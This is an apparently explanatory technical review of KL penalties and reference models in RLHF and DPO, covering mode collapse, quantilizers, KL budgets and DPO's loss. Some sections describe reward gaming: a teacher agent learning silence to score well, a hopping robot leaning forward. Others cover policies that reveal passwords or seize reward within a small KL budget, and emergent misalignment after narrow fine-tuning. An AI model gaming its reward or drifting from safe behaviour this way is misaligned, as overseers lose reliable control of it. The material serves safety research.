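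To test it, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. The new method's best results lowered this from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (with a beta of 1) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (with a beta of 0.1), or by about 29% and 41%. In the other four combinations of model and beta, the best threshold lowered it by between 13% and 26%. The target was the reward model, so the experiment does not show how well either method matched people's preferences.

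The trained models' responses also became longer and usually had lower entropy. For Llama-2-7B with a beta of 1, the average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Matching the reward model's preferences more closely therefore did not make the output more varied overall.

### Whether the KL term causes collapse or prevents it

Later work disagrees about how much the penalty contributes to making models' answers uniform. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, showing that if a share p of raters prefers a response, the optimal policy gives that response a probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives two responses equal probability, an 80 to 20 preference becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. A slight preference for one of two synonyms can likewise make the model use it almost exclusively.

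*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and lists strong KL penalties among the usual ways to limit it. The formula supports this account in one respect, since removing the penalty sets beta to zero and makes the policy more extreme. But raising beta to keep more variety also pulls the policy toward the reference model's preferences, as the column for a beta of 10 shows.

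A single weight has both effects because the penalty contains two terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + Σ π(y) · ln π_ref(y)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the reference term rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight, α for entropy and β for the reference term. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). In the 60–40 example with a reference probability of 0.2, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 gives A 57% of the time. A single weight for both terms gave A 27% of the time when set to 1 and 94% when set to 0.1.

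They tested Soft Preference Learning by training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, on HH-RLHF. When the model was trained with ordinary DPO, which has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective, the doctors in different stories often had the same name. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stories than DPO. It also damaged the text less than the common remedy of sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens. The best setting lay between the standard penalty and full proportionality. When the entropy weight was too high, the reference model had too little influence and the writing got worse, as it did with the entropy-only remedy.

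The reference model can matter more than in these examples when a task has a right answer. If a checker gives every correct solution the same reward, the optimal policy produces correct solutions in the same relative proportions as the reference model. For example, if a problem has a correct algebraic solution and a correct geometric one, and the reference model produces the algebraic one nine times as often, the optimal policy does too.

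Some newer methods do not preserve even this ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and guides the model's attempts. The copy favours attempts that resemble that solution, which is more likely to be of a common kind. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, reinforcement learning with any KL penalty above zero kept both groups. Self-distillation kept only the group that the base model slightly favoured, whatever the size of the penalty. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's variety only if the rest of the objective treats equally good answers alike.

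### Frozen, reset, combined and absent reference models

The reference is usually a frozen SFT model because, as Lambert explains, developers want to stay close to its style. The penalty also guards against over-optimisation, which can show up as repeated text, switches between languages, or readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

Developers can supplement the reference model with reference text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, lost performance on public language benchmarks. To recover it, OpenAI also rewarded the model for predicting samples of pretraining text. This second constraint, alongside the KL penalty, preserves whatever helps the model predict those samples.

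A reference model that the trainer periodically resets to the current policy is much less conservative than a frozen one. If every round reaches its optimum, each multiplies the odds by the same factor, so k rounds have the same result as one round with beta divided by k. In the 60–40 example with a reference probability of 0.2 and a beta of 1, the policy gives A 27% of the time after one round, 36% after two, 46% after three and 56% after four. After ten rounds it gives A 94% of the time, the same as after one round with a beta of 0.1. The original reference model's influence on any choice with a reward gap eventually disappears.

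A reset can also make a loss permanent. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one, and find that a method that reweights a frozen reference policy can only keep or reweight behaviours already in that policy. If a useful kind of refusal has fallen from 10% of responses to 1% when the trainer resets the reference, the new penalty pulls the model towards 1% instead of 10%.

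A KL penalty can also use several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* argues that a single reference offers a narrow range of knowledge and style, passes on its quirks and leaves other good models unused. It replaces the penalty with a weighted sum of the KL divergences from each reference and derives the first exact solution to the resulting problem. The sum equals the divergence from one composite model plus a constant, so the earlier formula applies with the composite as the reference. The composite is a normalised weighted geometric mean, computed for each response by raising every model's probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling.

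A geometric mean is a questionable way to broaden a model's range, because a low probability from any one reference can sharply reduce the composite probability. Suppose one model gives response A a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.01, and they have equal weights. An ordinary average would be about 0.41, but the composite gives A only 0.17. An earlier approximation by other researchers, which uses a harmonic mean, would give 0.06. If any reference gives a response zero probability, the composite does too. The designer must also choose the weights, which means deciding how much each model should count instead of which one to treat as normal.

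Finally, some developers use no reference model. Lambert also lists Open-Reasoner-Zero and RAGEN among the reasoning models that dropped the penalty. Besides long runs and more reliable rewards, Lambert gives the model's freedom to explore further during training as a reason. If a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers have less need for a penalty against responses that fool the reward. A new way of solving problems may also be very unlikely under the reference model, so the formula would penalize it heavily.

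Without the penalty, the objective scores equally rewarded answers the same, so it no longer favours the old model's mix of correct solutions. The old model still influences the result, because training starts from its weights and can reinforce only sampled responses. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train models to convergence, so policies usually stay fairly close to their starting point even without an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often has much the same effect as an explicit KL penalty. The length of such a run, like beta, partly determines how strongly the starting model influences the result, and extending the run weakens that influence.

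## How much protection closeness to a reference model gives

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safety measure, reasoning that a policy close to a trustworthy reference model should be trustworthy too. A simple proof shows how far this holds for one way of staying close, but a KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of the work, explains that the agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like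 a maximiser.

Suppose that every action also has a hidden cost that the score misses. A bound on the quantilizer's expected cost follows in three steps:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer.

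2. If the cost c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, so Q(a) · c(a) ≤ D(a) · c(a)/q.

3. Adding up over all actions gives

   Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer does not know what the costs are. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this guarantee.

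How much protection the bound gives depends on how often the base distribution causes disasters. If the base causes one in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. At a base rate of one in a hundred, the bound allows the quantilizer to cause a disaster every time, and it will if the disastrous actions score highest. The factor also compounds over repeated choices, so a 0.1-quantilizer that makes six separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under the assumption that costs are independent.

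The second step fails if the hidden term can be a benefit. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears when there is no limit on how much the score can understate an action's value. Large hidden benefits in some demonstrations could then offset disasters in others, so we could infer little about the top-scoring demonstrations from an acceptable average.

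Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the aim was to travel forward and stay up. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. But only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The proof applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks that approximated one from a limited sample. For example, the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only about 38 demonstrations.

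### What a KL budget allows

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become than it is under the reference distribution. A KL limit restricts only the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the reference ones, so a few responses can become vastly more likely if the rest change little.

Suppose an event has probability ε under the reference model and p under the new policy. The policy with the lowest KL divergence that reaches p scales up all the responses that cause the event by one factor and scales down all the others by another. The sum over responses then reduces to two terms:

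KL = p · ln( p/ε ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) )

If ε is one in a million and p is 9.5%, this is

0.095 · ln(95,000) + 0.905 · ln(0.905) ≈ 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00 nat

Limiting KL divergence from the reference model to 1 nat still lets a one-in-a-million event happen almost one time in ten. A quantilizer with a q of about 0.37 is also 1 nat from the reference model, because its divergence is ln(1/q), but it can raise the probability of the same event only to 2.7 in a million.

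| Divergence from the reference | Most that a KL limit allows | Most that a quantilizer with this divergence allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

A safer reference model improves the KL guarantee only slightly. If the event were a thousand times rarer under the reference model, at one in a billion, a KL budget of 1 nat would still allow it up to 5.9% of the time, whereas the quantilizer's limit would fall a thousandfold.

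These are worst cases, which a policy reaches only if the reward favours the event, though it doesn't have to favour it by much. With a beta of 0.1, the event's probability reaches 9.5% under the optimal policy if its reward is about 1.2 higher than that of everything else. The budget also covers the whole response, so 1 nat spread over 1,000 tokens is only 0.001 nats per token, which can make a loose limit look strict.

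### Closeness to an imitator

The reference model is often only an approximation of what people trust. For example, they may trust a group of human writers, while the reference model is a network trained to predict what those writers would say. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that a policy can be close to such a network and still be very far from the people the network imitates.

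Suppose that a trusted assistant never reveals a password and that its imitator reveals a password in one conversation per million. KL(assistant ‖ imitator) is then about 0.000001 nats. Imitation training minimises this divergence, so the imitator is almost perfect by this measure. But a policy with a KL(policy ‖ imitator) of 1 nat could reveal passwords in 9.5% of conversations. KL(policy ‖ assistant) would then be infinite, because the assistant never reveals one. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't guarantee that two distributions close to a third are close to each other.

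Cohen and colleagues' main theorem explains why even an ideal imitator would leave such openings. They assume a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted agent and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and reward-seeking behaviour after it. Past observations cannot distinguish the two, so the variant keeps a share of the imitator's belief that depends only on how much longer its program is. Once the event occurs, a new policy can behave as the variant predicts while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit set by that extra length. If the extra length were 100 bits, the limit would be 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats, however long the agent went on acting.

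More training data hardly changes this, because fairly simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars still encountering new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem shows that some policy within the limit gets nearly the highest possible reward. Such a policy is dangerous only if getting that much reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward, and the agent is capable enough to find the policy. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so the result may not apply to real models.

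Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an older open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, the original Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's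 in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but this did not reduce the share of silent turns.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour routine if the reference model shows it in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers in the training data were silent even that often. If they are right, Mixtral gave silence a high enough probability only because it imitated teachers imperfectly. However, they did not check the data, and they report only three runs per budget, having discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little. The experiment does support the idea that a policy can diverge from the reference model once, to switch to a simple, un-humanlike behaviour, and then continue that behaviour with almost no further divergence.

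The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted agent and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the chance of revealing a password is 0, 1% and 2% under three hypotheses, the imitator uses 0. Its probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted agent does. Therefore, if a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is within some limit, its KL divergence from the trusted agent is within the same limit. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

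### Rare, extreme errors in the reward

How much damage a policy can do within a KL limit depends partly on the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme values become rarer. The probability of a value above t falls at least exponentially as t grows in a *light-tailed* distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one.

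Suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.08 nats. Rewards above 100,000 occur once in ten billion responses, but producing them only 0.01% of the time also raises the average by at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. A policy can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as we like by producing higher rewards less often. If the chance were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

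If the extreme rewards are errors, such a policy may be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But they also prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit if true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality.

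To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was a very poor target for a policy with a KL penalty.

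These were small reward models, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to depend on quality, so the favourable theorem probably doesn't apply as stated. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training might not find the bad policies. A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart, so it can't occur when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

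### Collapse onto a few familiar strategies

Training with a reliable checker can still damage a model while the penalty stays low, because the policy can stay close to the reference while using only some of the reference's methods. Suppose a reference model solves a problem in ten ways, each equally often, and training makes it use one of them 99% of the time. The KL divergence in its usual order, with the policy first, is 2.2 nats. If the combined probability of the other nine ways then falls to one in a million, the divergence rises only to 2.3 nats. With the reference first, it rises from 3.8 to 12.1 nats. The usual penalty therefore barely distinguishes between using nine methods rarely and losing them almost completely.

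In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar asymmetry in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first trained it by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was about to decline. They then resumed training with this best checkpoint as the reference and tried four values of beta. Accuracy still declined at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, though later, while at 1.0 it held steady but stopped improving. Raising beta sharply reduced the KL divergence in the usual order but reduced the divergence in the opposite order much less, which suggests that the model was dropping some of the reference's solutions.

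Performance also deteriorated rapidly when Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference instead of the best checkpoint. Their method drops the penalty and adds a correct solution from the reference model to each group of attempts, so that training keeps reinforcing approaches the model could already use. It also optimises a mixture of the new policy and the reference. In their tests, accuracy with this method kept improving long after ordinary training had begun to fail.

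They attribute the collapse largely to the order of the KL divergence, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the order is not the main cause. They derive the optimal policy for the opposite order, in which each response has probability

β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy can also concentrate on one answer. Suppose that one of the ten methods earns 0.1 more reward than the rest and beta is 0.001. Under the usual penalty, the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as each of the others. Under the opposite penalty, it still takes about 99% of the probability, but each of the other nine keeps about 0.1%. Reversing the order does not prevent concentration here, though it keeps the other methods common enough for later training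 to find.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all sufficiently good answers to cancel differences in how likely the reference model is to produce them. They report better and more varied answers from language models with either order, and similar gains for models that design molecules.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, compared five training recipes on models from the Qwen and Phi families. One added a KL penalty and another used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Under all five, including these two, accuracy on AIME26 improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. The researchers group a model's attempts into strategies by whether a training step raises or lowers their probabilities together, and these groups largely match recognisable solution methods. As training continues, one strategy takes over.

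They also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot always prevent this, because a large enough lead in reward outweighs it. A strong penalty could still preserve several strategies when their rewards are close, but a penalty strong enough to stop the decline can also stop learning, as it did in ARMOR's run with a beta of 1.0. Huang, Xu and Li instead prompt the model with several methods for each problem during training and balance progress across the methods. This improved on the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.

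KL penalties preserve variety in some settings. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty maintains diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy when the base model is already reasonably capable, and that it can hinder learning when the base model is weak. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that compares only the correct answers of the trained and reference models. In a small simulation with five random seeds, this preserved more kinds of correct answer than penalties based on the whole reference distribution, without reducing accuracy.

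These experiments test problem solving, but a policy can lose uncommon safe behaviour just as easily, because dropping it adds very little to the usual penalty, as in the earlier example of a policy that stops refusing.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

The best evidence that closeness can protect a model comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty toward the original, presumably safe model could prevent this.

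They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one each about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples per dataset. Another model then judged Qwen's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data. The figures below are the percentages of answers it judged misaligned.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
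|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every case and made answers to general questions much more coherent. The researchers computed it only on the narrow training examples, so in this case staying close to the reference on one set of prompts also limited drift on very different ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed a similar pattern.

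The penalty also weakened the behaviour that the training examples taught. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the models to learn from the customers' data. Most people would be glad if a model failed to learn to give bad medical advice, so tests on harmless tasks are a better measure of this drawback.

In one such test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from 1% or less to between 30% and 38%, but accuracy did not improve with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm when the symbols kept their normal meanings, or on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This is probably because the original model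 was confident of the wrong answers when the symbols changed meaning, but had less to unlearn in Faroese. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one.

Adding safe examples to the training data worked better overall. The researchers picked harmless question-and-answer pairs to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% extra data of this kind reduced broad misalignment by about 94% on average, and the model could still learn both the narrow tasks and the altered arithmetic. However, 11% to 15% of its answers to general questions were judged incoherent, compared with about 2% or less with the KL penalty.

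Most of these scores come from single runs. The protection may also be easy to undo. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a model trained with a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty.

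## The reference model in direct preference optimization

A KL penalty compares the policy with its reference model on responses that the policy samples during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling, and the reference model affects the result only through the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The formula for the best KL-penalised policy starts from a reward and gives a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in the other direction, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best:

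1. Taking logarithms of π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z and rearranging gives

   r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose response y_w over response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels.

3. Putting the policy being trained in place of π*, and minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the raters' actual choices, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

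   L = −ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β · ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

The loss is easier to interpret after regrouping. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same difference for the reference model, the *reference margin*. Then

L = −ln σ( β · (Δ − Δ_ref) )

The loss falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, whether or not the policy margin is positive. If training moves one pair's margin from −10 to −5 and another's from +10 to +15, both pairs have the same loss, but the rejected response in the first pair is still about 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

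The gradient of the loss weights each pair by σ(−β · (Δ − Δ_ref)), which determines how strongly the pair affects the update. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even those the model already ranks correctly. A pair's weight then shrinks as the policy comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

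"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" recommends using the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from models that the developer doesn't have. In that case, the paper recommends training a reference model on the chosen responses, which makes it more likely to produce responses like the ones raters preferred, even before DPO begins.

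### What the loss leaves unconstrained

Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference model produces the first two with probability 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, which favours the first response over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has a probability of zero, so a policy that produces the third response 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always produces the first. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, could not learn to produce the third response, because its KL penalty rules out any response that the reference model never produces. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of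 one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though the comparisons did not include it.

The rejected responses also act as a baseline. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the loss without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, it is

π_DPO ∝ π_ref · ( π_w / π_l )^(1/β)

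When beta is 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference model, π_ref cancels and the policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. For example, the SFT model for the assistant that comments on business plans is frank 20% of the time. If that model is the reference, and 60% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones are frank, the trained assistant is frank 60% of the time. If the developer keeps the same pairs but uses a reference model that is frank half the time, the trained assistant is frank 86% of the time, because the rejected responses no longer match the reference.

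In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

### Premature satisfaction

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs with a negative reference margin, where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has brought the policy margin to −1. The rejected response was about 20 times as likely as the chosen one and is now about 2.7 times as likely. Because the policy margin is now 2 above the reference margin, the pair's weight has fallen from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.119, even though the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Yuan and colleagues call this *premature satisfaction*.

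Conversely, when the reference margin is 3 and the policy margin has fallen to 1, the weight is 0.881, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Premature satisfaction slows learning but does not stop it, because the weight never reaches zero. It can also be consistent with the KL-penalised objective. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen response, beta is 1 and the reference margin is −3, the optimal policy margin is about −2.6. A policy that still favours the rejected response is then the intended compromise between the raters and the reference model. It is a failure only if the developer wanted the raters' majority preference to override the reference model.

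The reference model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so the pair has a negative reference margin. Yuan and colleagues computed these margins for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of more than 60,000 pairs labelled with GPT-4's scores. Better-aligned versions had fewer negative margins, but even the best of them, which had already been through preference training, had negative margins on about 45% of pairs. Some of these reflect length rather than a preference for worse content. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, so when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, the margin will often be negative however good the chosen response is.

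Their remedy, HyPO, changes one line of the loss. It replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), so a negative reference margin counts as zero. In the example, the pair's weight rises from 0.119 to 0.731. (Raheja and Pochhi describe a different method with the same name, which adds a KL penalty on newly sampled responses to DPO.)

In a run otherwise identical to DPO, the change raised the share of evaluation pairs the model ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. The HyPO model also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. Yuan and colleagues' main result is much larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, but that version also used a better-aligned reference model and required every pair to clear an additional margin. Without either addition, the average win rate in tests on Llama 3 was 4.7 percentage points above DPO's, compared with 8.9 points for the full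 method, so the one-line change accounts for roughly half the gain.

HyPO ignores the reference model only when that model disagrees with the label, which helps if the label is right. If the label is wrong and the reference model is right, DPO gives the pair less weight as training proceeds, whereas HyPO keeps training the policy toward the wrong response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify this kind of label noise.

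### Ranking accuracy and quality as beta varies

An earlier study, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), casts doubt on how much correct rankings matter. It trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, with different values of beta, using each model as its own reference. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which has about 800 instructions and uses GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback validation pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability.

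| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rises steadily as beta falls, and the weight formula may explain why. For a pair's weight to drop to 0.119, the policy's margin has to exceed the reference margin by 20 nats when beta is 0.1, and by 200 nats when beta is 0.01. With a smaller beta, more pairs therefore keep influencing training until their order reverses.

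The scores, however, peak at a beta of 0.01 or 0.02 and fall at smaller values. The Mistral model ranked 70% of pairs correctly with a beta of 0.005 and fewer than half with a beta of 0.1, but it scored higher with 0.1. A model can therefore write better responses while getting many rankings wrong, so HyPO's higher ranking accuracy is weaker evidence in its favor than its win rate.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to a small number of tokens. With a weak constraint, some tokens became thousands of times less likely than under the reference model. The token that ends a response was suppressed the most, so responses grew longer. They conclude that a constraint on whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

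### Changing only the reference model

In most DPO experiments, the starting model is also the reference model, so changing one changes both. Liu and colleagues separated them by keeping the starting model and the data fixed and trying two stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of beta.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
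|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Changing only the reference model moved the Mistral model's score by up to almost five points. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the strongest reference, scored 34.40 on the benchmark itself, against 20.55 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but was the worse of the two as a reference for the Mistral model. Tulu 2 became slightly worse after training with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, and produced degenerate text when beta was 0.1 or lower.

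Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 comes from the same family as the Mistral model, and Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2. This explanation fits the results, but it was made after the fact for four combinations, and Tulu 2's gain of 0.71 points from the Llama reference is small enough to be chance. Nobody has a reliable way to measure compatibility in advance. KL divergence is a candidate, but Liu and colleagues note that estimates of it vary too much.

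With a separate reference, the pairs also no longer all start with a weight of 0.5. If beta is 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 when the new reference's margin is 20 nats above the starting model's, and 0.12 when it is 20 nats below. If the reference favours the responses that raters preferred, training therefore initially gives more weight to the pairs where it favours them most strongly.

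### A preference reversal under a uniform reference

Some faults of DPO do not come from a badly chosen reference. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO's derivation assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to responses. A real model can express only the rewards β · ln(π/π_ref) that some setting of its weights produces, and it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses.

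If the raters' true reward is among those the model can express, DPO finds it. Otherwise DPO performs a *projection*, selecting the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the raters'. It measures closeness by summing the KL divergences for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

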